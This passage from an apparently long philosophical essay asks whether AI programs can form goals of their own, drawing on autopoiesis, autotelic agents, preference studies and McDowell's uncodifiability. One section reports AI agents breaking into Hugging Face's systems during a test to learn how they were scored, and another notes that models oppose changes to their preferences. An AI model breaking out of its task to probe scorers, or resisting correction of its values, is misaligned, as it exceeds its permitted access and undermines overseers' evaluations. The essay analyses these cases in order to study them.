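In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used these ideas to define an agent. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system's own activity, and not an observer's choice, determines what belongs to it.
- Asymmetry: the system is the source of some of its dealings with its surroundings, which do not simply act on it.
- Normativity: the system regulates those dealings by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

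A bacterium meets all the conditions of the 2009 definition. It makes the membrane that separates it from the water, it spends energy to drive its flagella, and its swimming succeeds if it helps keep the bacterium alive. The swimming can also fail. In 1969, the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. An engineer could say that the receptors are working perfectly, because they respond to these chemicals as they always do. By that definition, something has still gone wrong for the bacterium, because swimming towards these chemicals does not help keep it alive.

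A thermostat partly meets the asymmetry condition, since it both responds to the room's temperature and changes it. But its manufacturer decided which parts make up the thermostat, and its owner chose the temperature. If the room stays cold, the owner suffers, not the thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Matter of Time*. Someone else specified what the thermostat senses, what it controls and what counts as success, whereas an organism has to produce and maintain the structures with which it senses and acts.

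A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model until it finishes a task. The agent does better than the thermostat on asymmetry, because it can take hundreds of actions that nobody specified. Individuality is more of a problem, because the same trained network can work on many tasks at once, and an operator can copy one agent's notes and start a second agent from them. A bacterium also becomes two, but it carries out the division itself. The agent can fail at its task, but its training and instructions determine what the task is. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that a trained language model, taken by itself, does not maintain the hardware and energy supply it needs to operate.

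Barandiaran and his co-authors defined an agent as something that helps to sustain itself through what it does. By this definition, a program that generated goals nobody had given it, as some researchers say theirs do, would not be an agent unless pursuing those goals helped to keep it in existence. The definition is useful for sorting systems into kinds, but it cannot prove that a program has no ends of its own, because it rests on an assumption about where such ends come from.

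### Did natural selection give organisms their goals?

Organisms did not choose their first goals either. Bacteria swim towards sugar because their ancestors did and left more offspring than their rivals. Dennett based an objection on this in 1987, using a story about someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century. To keep a hibernation capsule powered and protected for some four hundred years, the traveller houses it in a robot that can move about, find energy and avoid danger. Nobody can foresee what the robot will meet, so the traveller has to let it make its own plans, including when to cooperate or compete with other robots. All its goals derive from the traveller's wish to survive.

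Dennett thought people are in the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that genes build to preserve themselves. If the robot's goals are not really its own because they serve the traveller, then neither are ours, since they serve our genes.

Defenders reply that natural selection is not a designer, because it has no wishes to pass on to organisms as the traveller does to the robot. Selection explains why self-maintaining organisms exist, but what is good for an organism depends on how it is organised now. A bacterium that formed by chance, without ancestors, would still need food.

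This is a good reply, but if only present organisation counts, then a system's history cannot disqualify it from having its own goals. The fact that a person chose a program's goals is then no longer an objection. Jaeger seems to accept this for living things. He predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the broad intelligence of people, it will come from a biological laboratory. Scientists would have made it for their own purposes, but it could still have its own goals.

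When Jaeger writes that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, the important question is whether the system would lose anything by dropping them, not who supplied them. Dennett's robot is a difficult case for both sides. The traveller it protects dies if the robot fails, but if the robot must also find its own energy and repair its own parts, it has something to lose too.

### Ends that survival does not explain

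Some ends conflict with staying alive. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and a hunger striker may die for a cause. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own reproduction. Full siblings share half their genes by descent on average, so an animal that dies to save three of them preserves 3 × ½ = 1.5 times the genes it loses, and selection can favour its behaviour. Jaeger admits that this does not explain human suicide, but says suicide takes considerable effort because a person has to overcome the instinct to survive.

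These answers do little to support the argument. Inclusive fitness explains why self-sacrifice evolved, but defenders have just argued against Dennett that an organism's ends depend on its present organisation, not its evolutionary history. A bee's sting does nothing for the bee's self-production. The effort suicide takes shows that survival is a powerful end, but the hunger striker can still judge that her cause matters more, so her survival is not what makes the cause matter to her.

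Mathematics is at least as hard to explain. A mathematician has to be alive to work on a theorem, and her work may pay for her food, but neither fact explains why she cares whether the theorem is true. The claim that other ends build on survival is obviously true if it means that one must survive to pursue them. The argument requires the much less plausible claim that survival is what makes other ends matter.

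The best reply is that habits and ways of life can maintain themselves, as bodies do. A habit maintains itself when each repetition makes the next more likely, and it fades if the person stops. Someone who does mathematics gains skills, unsolved problems and colleagues that draw her back to it, until being a mathematician is a way of life that she can keep up or lose. A failed proof is then bad for her as a mathematician, even though it does her body no harm. A hunger striker might let her body die to preserve the person she has become. Di Paolo and Barandiaran have both developed this idea, which covers far more of human life than metabolism does.

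The idea that habits can create ends also weakens the case against programs, because habits don't produce molecules as a metabolism does. In 2014, Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot in which each movement made similar movements more likely in similar circumstances. Under some conditions, it developed self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. These patterns are very far from a mathematician's vocation, but a defender who thinks that habits can create ends has to explain why the robot's habits don't, and can't just answer that the robot has no metabolism. The defender could say that habits create ends only in a body that is already alive, but would have to argue for that separately.

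### Material or organisation?

Few of these writers think carbon has special powers. Jaeger says that organisms contain the same elements as non-living things and differ from them in organisation. If so, someone might be able to build a machine with the right organisation.

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built an early candidate, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a needle that moved in response to the currents from all of them. The connections did not change as long as the needles stayed near the middle. If a needle went too far, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings with random values, which changed how the unit responded. The switching continued until the needles settled, even after Ashby reversed a connection. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and Ashby did not have to work out in advance which ones would be stable.

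Di Paolo drew on Ashby's work, but Ashby's homeostat falls short of adaptivity because it changes its settings only after a needle has crossed a limit. Ashby also chose the limits. The homeostat does not begin to fall apart when a needle leaves its range, so that outcome is a failure only because of Ashby's interest in the experiment.

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that would have to keep their internal conditions within a range their bodies could tolerate. They objected that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out whose goals they are. Their robots would have soft bodies with many sensors, which could register damage such as a tear. Man and Damasio thought this design might give a robot a source of motivation and an equivalent of feelings with which to evaluate its actions. They did not report having built one.

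Damage to such a robot would be real and could destroy it. A critic can object that its designers would have to make it avoid damage and could as easily make it seek damage out. But a mutation could also make a bacterium swim towards poison, and neither the bacterium nor the robot would last long. A more serious difference from organisms is that Man and Damasio's robots would not make their own parts. Jaeger thinks a program would have to generate its own hardware to its own specifications, which requires much more flexible materials than engineers now have. Software can already rewire some electronic circuits, but only within limits set by their makers.

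Another doubt about vulnerable robots concerns experience. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that a robot's sensors only turn physical forces into numbers, so its program has no more contact with the world than one without sensors. If so, a tear in the robot's skin would reach the program as just another number. But their argument is mainly about consciousness, which they think depends on metabolism and not on abstract computation, and they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. The argument does not settle which systems have ends, since Jaeger attributes goals to bacteria without attributing any mental life to them.

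López-Díaz and Gershenson call their theory "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding". A virus outside its host is made of biological material but does not count as an agent, because it does not regenerate the structures it depends on. They leave open whether xenobots, small machines built from living cells, qualify, because that depends on tests of whether the group of cells can repair and reorganise itself as a whole. A language model does not qualify alone, but it could become part of a larger system that regenerated what it needed, and that whole system would then be the agent. They treat building such a system as a future experimental goal.

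They also propose ways to measure how close a system comes. One is the Semantic Closure Index, which is based on interpreters, the parts of a system that connect a signal to its consequences. Investigators weight each interpreter by how much it helps keep the system going. They then add up the weights of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains and divide by the total weight of all interpreters. Suppose a robot relies on a camera with a weight of 5, a motor controller with a weight of 3 and a touch-sensitive skin with a weight of 2. If only the skin can repair itself, the index is 2/10 = 0.2. A bacterium that maintains all its interpreters would score 1.

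López-Díaz and Gershenson regard the index as preliminary and do not think any single measure is sufficient. The result also depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. A language model does not repair its servers, but the company that runs it does. If the boundary includes the engineers and the revenue that pays them, far more of the interpreters count as internal and the index rises. Investigators would still need evidence that this larger system maintains itself as a single unit. Even if it did, the company, not the model, would have staying in existence as an end.

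## The case that artificial systems can form goals

Many researchers who build AI systems look at what a system does with its goals, whatever keeps it running, and some of them say that their programs already set goals of their own. That phrase covers several abilities. Suppose a young woman's parents have enrolled her at a medical school. She might set her own goals in five ways, each of which leaves less of the choice to other people:

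1. Choosing subgoals. She has to pass an anatomy exam and decides to start with the bones of the hand.
2. Inventing goals to practise on. She tries to draw those bones from memory in under a minute, though no exam will ask for this.
3. Acquiring preferences that no designer stated. She comes to like drawing more than medicine, which neither her parents nor her teachers intended.
4. Revising standing goals on reflection. She thinks it over and gives up medicine to become an illustrator.
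5. Originating the standards by which goals are judged. She used to rank careers by how many people they help, and she works out a different way to rank them.

A system could reach one of these grades without reaching an earlier one. A cat, for example, has preferences that nobody designed but may never invent an exercise for itself.

Programs can choose subgoals, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and can even learn what makes a good subgoal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that looks for states that many successful attempts have in common, such as being at a doorway in a building. But the final goal in such programs still comes from outside, so Colas and colleagues do not count them as systems that generate their own goals.

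### Agents that set themselves exercises

They do count autotelic agents, whose name comes from the Greek for "self" and "end". These come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Normally an engineer supplies both the task and the reward. An autotelic agent starts without a task and has to build a range of skills by setting itself goals and checking whether it has reached them.

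An agent that chooses its own goals needs a goal space, the set of goals it can choose from. Each goal has a description, such as a target position for a block, and a function that measures success, such as whether the block is within a centimetre of the target. The agent also needs a goal-conditioned policy, usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and goal and returns the next action. The agent can then use the same network to push a block left on one attempt and right on the next. It picks a goal, tries to reach it, records what happened and adjusts the network. It can also learn from failures. If it tried to push a block to the corner of a table and the block stopped in the middle, it can treat the attempt as a success at moving a block to the middle.

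The agent still has to decide what to practise. One popular rule is to favour goals on which it is making learning progress, measured as the change in its success rate. Suppose an agent's success at fetching a ball has gone from 0.90 to 0.92, at stacking blocks from 0.20 to 0.45, and at lifting a table from 0 to 0. The changes are 0.02, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.27. If the agent samples goals in proportion to these changes, it will choose them with the following frequencies:

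- fetching the ball: 0.02 / 0.27 ≈ 7%
- stacking blocks: 0.25 / 0.27 ≈ 93%
- lifting the table: 0 / 0.27 = 0%

The agent spends nearly all its time on the skill it is acquiring. Most versions of the rule count a fall in success as much as a rise, so an agent that starts to forget how to fetch the ball will go back to it. An agent that follows learning progress also soon stops trying to make a coin land heads, because its success rate never changes for long. An agent that favoured goals of medium difficulty could keep trying for ever, because it would succeed half the time.

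An agent with many goals can't keep testing itself on all of them to measure its progress. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) addresses this with a small language model that learns to predict its own success. It estimates from a goal's description how likely the agent is to achieve it, and measures progress by comparing that estimate with one from an earlier version of itself. Because similar descriptions produce similar estimates, success at growing one plant also raises the estimates for others.

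The researchers tested the method in a text world called Little-Zoo, where an agent needs water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. The agent had 25,000 goals to choose from. Four fifths of these were impossible, for instance because there was no water, and only one in a thousand involved growing a carnivore. After 500,000 attempts, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. Agents that chose goals at random or tracked each goal separately did not achieve this. An agent learned faster when people had told it which goals belonged together.

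MAGELLAN also chooses goals at random in at least one attempt in five. At that minimum, the shares in the example above would become 12.6%, 80.7% and 6.7%, so the agent would occasionally try to lift the table again in case it had become possible.

This agent selects its exercises but does not invent them, because Gaven and colleagues supplied all 25,000. IMAGINE, a program that Colas and colleagues describe, creates new goals by finding patterns in the sentences that express its known goals and recombining them. If it had learned to grasp a red ball and grow a blue plant, it could set itself the goal of growing a red plant. Another program earns reward when a second network can identify, from the states it visits, which skill it was practising, so nobody has to specify the skills. But such programs were a minority when Colas and colleagues wrote. Of the 27 systems they classify, 21 relied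 on engineers to define what counts as achieving a goal.

### Whose curiosity is it?

Even a program that invents every exercise follows a rule that an engineer chose. The rule makes it favour goals on which its success rate is changing, and the program can't decide to favour something else. A critic can conclude that all its goals are derived, since each serves an end that somebody else gave it.

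The critic would then have to say the same of human curiosity, since Colas and colleagues point out that evolution produced the process by which people discover skills. If the critic replies that only a system's present organisation matters, then the engineer's choice can't count against the program either, as with Dennett's survival robot.

A better objection concerns how the program works now. When an autotelic agent stops getting better at stacking blocks, it stops choosing to stack them, except at random. It never stacked them for the sake of stacking. A child who has learned to swim, by contrast, may keep swimming for the rest of her life.

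Learning progress is therefore the only thing in autotelic agents that resembles a final end, and they cannot question it. A person has concerns besides curiosity, and she can ask whether a subject is worth her attention. An autotelic agent would practise a useless skill as readily as a valuable one if it improved equally fast at both. These agents show that an algorithm can invent goals to practise on, but not that it can acquire a new final end.

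### Preferences elicited by forced choice

Language models may offer a better case, because training could give them preferences that no engineer wrote down. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two at a time, asked which outcome it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

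Next they tried to summarise each model's answers by giving every outcome a utility, a number that expresses how much the model favours it. Since answers vary, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If *x* has an average utility of 1.0, *y* has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18, that value is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. If the utilities also predict choices that were not used to calculate them, the model's preferences are coherent, in the sense that they fit a single ranking.

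Utility scores fitted the larger models' preferences well. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to an apartment, and the apartment to the kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. A simple statistical tool could also recover much of the ranking from the networks' internal activity.

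Coherence alone does not mean that the preferences are new, because developers deliberately train models to favour some things, such as being helpful. But some results look like preferences that nobody intended. According to Mazeika and colleagues, answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny this preference if asked outright. The preference rankings of different companies' models also became more alike as the models grew. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text.

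In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that answers like these reveal stable preferences. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then changed only the layout, for example by listing the possible answers in reverse order. This often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. They also had the models compare cover letters written in culturally different styles. Asking a model to explain itself before giving a rating significantly changed the ratings for three of the six cultural contrasts.

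Khan and colleagues then repeated the comparison of lives across 11 countries. When GPT-4o had to favour one country, it ranked them unequally, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When it could also answer "no preference", it chose that answer every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias may come from the way the question forces a choice.

A defender of the original result can say that the neutral answer is less revealing, because a prejudiced person will also say that all lives are equal if given that option. Mazeika and colleagues had already checked for some effects of wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and buried the questions in long software logs, and the rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed. They also noticed that a model sometimes picks "A" regardless of the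 order of the outcomes. They treat this as a sign of indifference, and doing so makes their utilities better at predicting the model's other choices.

These findings can be reconciled if models, like people, have stable preferences when the outcomes differ greatly and unstable ones when they are close. Most people would choose a cure for a disease over a kayak however the question was worded, but their choice between two shades of white paint might depend on which they saw first. If models are similar, the low rate of cycles is good evidence of an ordering, but the exchange rate between Americans and Japanese is not. Khan and colleagues allow that models' preferences may be stable in particular cases.

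It's also unclear whose preferences the method measures. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as a particular politician, they could calculate utilities for that politician too. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated closely with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's (0.98) and hardly at all with the simulated Donald Trump's (0.13). A model can evidently give consistent answers as someone else, so its usual answers might also belong to a character it has learned to play, the helpful assistant. But because the model plays that character in nearly every conversation, the character's preferences are arguably the best candidate for the model's own.

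A model's behaviour when nobody asks about its preferences would be better evidence that it has goals. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents analysed medical data about an exposure labelled as a vaccine, as alcohol or as "exposure X". With neutral instructions, an agent using the model GLM-5.2 concluded that the vaccine was harmful in 12% of runs. This rose to 28% when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when they also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. The data stayed the same, and clearer instructions brought the vaccine results closer to those for the other labels. So the agent seems to have used the freedom left by less specific instructions to favour the vaccine. This need not reflect a preference, however. An analyst who knows that vaccines are mostly safe may reasonably want stronger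 evidence before calling one harmful, and the agent may have brought the same belief to the data.

Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that training can produce preferences no designer stated, at least in the sense of stable tendencies to choose some options over others. It is harder to tell from answers to a questionnaire whether a model would make an effort to satisfy them.

### Actions that nobody requested

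In 2026, AI agents put considerable effort into things nobody had asked them to do. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored rather than steal its answers.

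One can read this as the agents forming a new goal. No one told them to find out about the scoring, and doing so took them far outside their task. They persisted and worked together, as people do when something matters to them.

On the other reading, the agents had found a new way to pursue a goal they already had. Training rewards an agent for scoring well, and anyone who wants a high score has a reason to find out how the scorer works. The agents would then have chosen a very unwelcome subgoal. I think METR's judgement fits this reading better, because an agent is more likely to investigate a scorer to get a high score than to care about the scorer for its own sake.

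An action that nobody requested is poor evidence that a system has formed a new end. Dennett's robot R1 brought out a bomb that nobody had asked for, but only through an oversight. The agents seem to have intended what they did, but an intended action may still be only a means to an end someone else set. A contractor who bribes a planning officer does something his client never requested, yet he may be doing it only to finish the client's house.

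The two readings could both be partly true, because a means can turn into an end. Sweet tastes once guided our ancestors to food that gave them energy, yet people now enjoy sweeteners that provide almost none. Similarly, an agent often rewarded in training for investigating scorers might keep doing so even when it gained nothing. Researchers could test this by giving similar agents a task with no score, or one whose scoring they already fully understood. Neglecting the task to investigate how it might be marked would be evidence of an acquired preference. If the agents did the task instead, the earlier behaviour was probably a means.

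### Revising goals and judging them

There is much less evidence that AI systems revise their standing goals on reflection. Mazeika and colleagues studied a related question by asking models to rate futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. A model that preferred a kayak to a horse, for example, might rate a future in which it preferred the horse. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. This is at least a preference about preferences, similar to that of someone who would hate to become cruel. But the models were stating preferences about imaginary futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

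The researchers also changed a model's preferences by training a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Standing preferences can therefore change, but here the researchers changed them. Reflective revision would require the system to find a reason against one of its goals and give up the goal for that reason.

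An artificial system would also need a goal that lasts long enough for it to reconsider. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) observes that most current agents still wait for an outside trigger, usually a request, and that a language model can reason fluently without keeping any durable commitments. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, and the obstacle it describes may not last. An agent that keeps notes for months could record a standing goal in them and delete it after reading something that counted against it. It would still be unclear whether the agent deleted the goal for the reason it gave, or would have deleted it anyway if the notes had been worded differently.

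In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it now had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Tasks that long must involve many subgoals, and the system apparently chooses those while people decide what is worth researching. The statement describes how OpenAI divides the work, so it does not show that the system would be unable to suggest priorities. A firm might reasonably keep that decision for itself even if a program could make it. But if the system did suggest priorities, OpenAI would still judge them by its own standards.

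Originating such standards is the hardest grade to find evidence for, partly because it's unclear what would count. Some autotelic agents learn their own measures of success, but these only determine whether the agent has reached a goal, not whether the goal was worth reaching. The student who finds a new way to rank careers does more, but she still needs a reason to prefer the new ranking, such as that it fits what she admires in other people, and that reason relies on a standard she already had. If originating a standard means forming one without relying on an earlier one, people can't do it either. If it means using some standards to correct others, a program that reflected on its goals might do it too, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether any program has.

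### What it takes to be an agent

Functional accounts of agency offer a reply to anyone who accepts these results but denies that a program has goals. On these accounts, a program has goals if its internal states function in the right way, whatever the system is made of. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He adds that systems that use a model of their surroundings to predict the results of their actions can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A robot of this kind might leave a block off a tower because it predicts that adding the block would make the tower fall.

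Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), thinks it more informative to give each system a profile than to ask whether it is an agent. The profile covers how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and how well it can act for reasons. It can show differences between systems that a single verdict on agency would hide. The agent in Little-Zoo chooses what to practise but affects nothing outside a text game. The agents that broke into Hugging Face affected the world a great deal, but they may have been pursuing an end that their training gave them.

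Those who think goals require self-maintenance object that a system could do all this and have nothing at stake. A functionalist can reply that this adds a condition which needs its own argument. Another objection concerns freedom. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes agents as systems for which things can be "up to them", always within a changing framework of influences. It also reports the philosopher Helen Steward's view that agency, even in very simple animals, is incompatible with determinism. On that view, a program whose every step follows from its code and input would not be an agent.

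A programmer could easily make a program less predictable by connecting it to a source of true randomness, such as radioactive decay, but few people would think this made the program's choices its own. Steward's defenders can agree and say that the animal itself, not chance, has to settle what happens. But then they have to explain what this settling involves and why no program could do it, and they can't explain either by claiming that the world is undetermined.

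Ferreira considers an agent autonomous if nobody holds a revocable authority over what it may do on their behalf, even if its goals came from outside. This is a sensible way to track who is responsible for a system, but an agent that is autonomous in this sense could still be pursuing the end its makers gave it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, question whether there is a plain fact to find. They take up the conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set for agency, divide them into four, and argue that one can apply each of the four only after making a choice that the system does not make for us:

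- Boundary. When someone pokes at things with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Source of action. Whether a system causes what it does depends on which variables we include in our causal model.
- Goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it aimed to roll downhill. Some further principle has to tell us which of these attributions mean anything.
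- Adaptation. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts to its input in one sense and never changes in another.

They call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame.

Colas and colleagues discuss Agent57, a program that plays video games, in their survey of autotelic agents (agents that set their own goals). Before each attempt, Agent57 picks how much weight to give to the game's score and how much to a reward for exploring. Its makers did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 sets its own goals if the mechanism that picks the weights is counted as part of the agent; otherwise, the surrounding software sets them.

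Defenders of self-maintenance can reply that a cell makes its own boundary, so a biologist does not have to choose where to draw it. This is their strongest argument, since no such process separates Agent57's network from the software around it. But a biologist still has to decide that self-production is what makes a goal meaningful, and Abel and colleagues could call this decision part of a frame.

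Abel and colleagues are less convincing when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat turns up the heating and a broken one does not. Crediting the working thermostat with a goal therefore helps us predict what it will do, whereas for the broken one it is enough to know that it is stuck. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as a possible principle for choosing between frames but leave the matter open. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical and not formally proved. Even if agency is relative to a frame, that would not make it unreal. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but observers in every frame agree on whether two cars collide.

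Likewise, where we draw Agent57's boundary does not affect whether it will change the weights before its next attempt, or what would make it do so. It affects only whether we describe the choice as Agent57's own. Someone who says that a program's goals always come from outside it therefore has to say where the program's boundary lies, and has to draw it no more narrowly than for people, whose hunger and curiosity also come from mechanisms they did not choose.

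## Whether a limit on rules is also a limit on choosing ends

Even if no program could find what is relevant, it would not follow that no program could have ends of its own. The *Sphex* wasp seems to have ends although it is very bad at noticing when its routine no longer serves them. To get from one limit to the other, someone has to show that choosing ends depends on finding what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues do connect the two abilities, but in the opposite direction:

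1. Nothing can be relevant to a system that has no goals of its own.
2. Algorithms have no goals of their own.
3. Therefore, nothing can be relevant to an algorithm.

This argument is valid, but a program's failure to find what is relevant would not prove the second premise, just as a runner's failure to win a race does not prove that the runner never entered. Jaeger instead supports that premise with the fact that programs do not make themselves. The regress of search spaces is a separate argument that does not involve goals, so even if it succeeded, it would not settle the question of a program's ends either.

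A program that succeeded would be a bigger problem for Jaeger and colleagues. If Astra found what was relevant in a game, the first premise implies that Astra had goals of its own. They can reply that the patrols were relevant only to the people who wanted Astra to win, and that nothing was relevant *to Astra*. This reply protects the first premise by making it nearly true by definition, but nothing about what Astra can do then follows from it.

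Their theory also partly supports a critic who argues that a system unable to determine what is relevant cannot choose its own ends. When an organism acts on what it finds relevant, its surroundings change, and this can give it new goals. An animal that noticed very little would therefore acquire few new goals, but it would still have its first goal, staying alive.

### What being a good parent now requires

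Practical philosophy offers a stronger link. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai objected in a 1962 essay, *Deliberation Is of Ends*, that serious deliberation is largely about which ends to pursue. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, thought Aristotle had left room for this, because something can promote an end in two ways. It can be a means to the end, as a cloak is a means to keeping warm, or a constituent of the end, which in itself counts as achieving the end at least in part.

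Suppose a father wants to be a good parent to his fifteen-year-old daughter. For years this has meant cooking, checking homework and driving her to swimming. This term her marks have fallen, she has given up swimming, and she has twice asked whether he will be at home on Thursday. He has also promised a client work that will fill his evenings until the summer. He begins to look for a tutor, which is a means to better marks. Then he realises that she never used to ask when he would be home. He decides that being a good parent now requires him to be in the house in the evenings and to stop asking about school. Spending his evenings this way is a constituent of his end, because it is part of being a good parent to her.

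The father worked out what he was aiming at by noticing one fact among many, not by deducing it from a definition of good parenting. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes such judgement in two stages. First, a person's whole idea of how to live makes one fact stand out from all those that might engage one of his concerns. Then that fact and the matching concern together explain what he does. In McDowell's example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. Her concern for the friend explains why she might do this, but not why she acted on that concern rather than on her wish to enjoy herself. A ranking of concerns would explain it, but McDowell thinks nobody could set one in advance for every situation.

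He holds that this kind of judgement cannot be codified. However subtle a code someone wrote, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind about how to live. The father might adopt the rule "be at home when your child asks for you". That rule would serve him badly next year if his daughter kept asking because she was afraid to go out, and she needed encouragement to leave the house.

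One could object that moral principles needn't be so rigid. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, describes how W. D. Ross listed about six basic duties, including keeping promises and doing good to others. Each duty always counts, but any can be outweighed by another. If the father always put promises first, he would have to finish the client's work however badly his daughter needed him. Ross left such conflicts to judgement. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress wrote the standard textbook of principles for medical ethics, and at first they told readers to balance the principles against one another. Furlan reports that they later recommended making the principles more specific to avoid most conflicts, but still relied on balancing for the rest. So it may be possible to write down the considerations that count, but not how much each should count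 in every case.

These ideas give the best argument from a limit on rules to a limit on choosing ends:

1. Many important ends are vague, and nobody can act on a vague end without specifying it.
2. Specifying an end well requires noticing which facts are salient.
3. No set of principles that someone could state and apply captures which facts are salient.
4. Therefore, a system that only applies such principles cannot reliably work out what its own ends require.

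The argument works well against Dennett's robot R2D1. If its designers told it to be a good parent, it would be no better at finding the remark about Thursday than it was at finding the bomb. But the argument concerns the content of an end, not its source. The father already wanted to be a good parent. A robot that could not specify this end might still have it, just as a person can sincerely want a good life without knowing how to live one.

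The dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* also addresses the worry that specifying an end might be arbitrary. It responds by reconstructing Aristotle's phronesis, or practical wisdom. Specifying an end can be hard because a person's other ends affect how best to do it, and those ends may conflict. The father's need to earn a living, for example, limits how many evenings he can give up. But even a wise father would be specifying an end he already had. Richardson thinks that deliberation can extend to an ultimate end, and he tries to show this through examples. He acknowledges the sceptical objection that ordinary people never take it that far. The argument for a link does not require them to, because the father's problem is an ordinary one.

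### From uncodifiable to uncomputable

A critic who extends the argument to neural networks has to add that no algorithm can compute what nobody can codify, which McDowell does not claim. He attacks the assumption that anyone who acts consistently must be following a formula. In his main example, taken from Wittgenstein, a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is doing the same as before. His answers up to 1,000 fitted both "add 2" and whatever he was really doing. McDowell concludes that it explains nothing to imagine a psychological mechanism that guarantees the right continuation.

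However, McDowell allows that scientists might discover a *physiological* mechanism that gave them good reason to expect the pupil to continue normally. If a bodily mechanism can produce uncodifiable judgement, McDowell's argument gives no reason why a program could not reproduce what that mechanism does. Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour is also compatible with this possibility.

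McDowell's description of teaching fits machine learning fairly well. A pupil sees a few examples, hears some talk about them, and goes on to handle new cases. McDowell says the teaching changes which situations she treats as similar. Training does this to a neural network too. Supposing that the pupil extracts a universal formula from the examples does not help, because she would have had to guess the formula. McDowell adds that she can learn from so little only because she shares a human nature and a way of life with her teacher. A network does not share these, which may be why it needs so many more examples, but this makes the skill harder to learn without putting it beyond computation.

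Another feature of McDowell's account seems harder to program. He thinks that when a brave person does her duty, the danger is "silenced", meaning that she does not see it as a reason to run away at all, rather than as a reason that her duty outweighs. A program that added up fixed weights for each consideration could not do this, but a program can let one consideration change the weight of another. The client's annoyance might count for 3 on an ordinary evening and 0 on an evening when the daughter is in danger.

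McDowell has a better reason to distinguish people from such programs. He imagines a pupil who writes 1,002 and 1,004, as everyone expects, but feels that mere habit has replaced his understanding. His answers are right, but their making sense to him is no longer why he gives them. A critic could say that a program is always in this position. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the failure of rules. It is a claim about whether the program's judgements are really its own, which the argument from uncodifiability was supposed to help us decide.

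### Hume, Bostrom and the salesman

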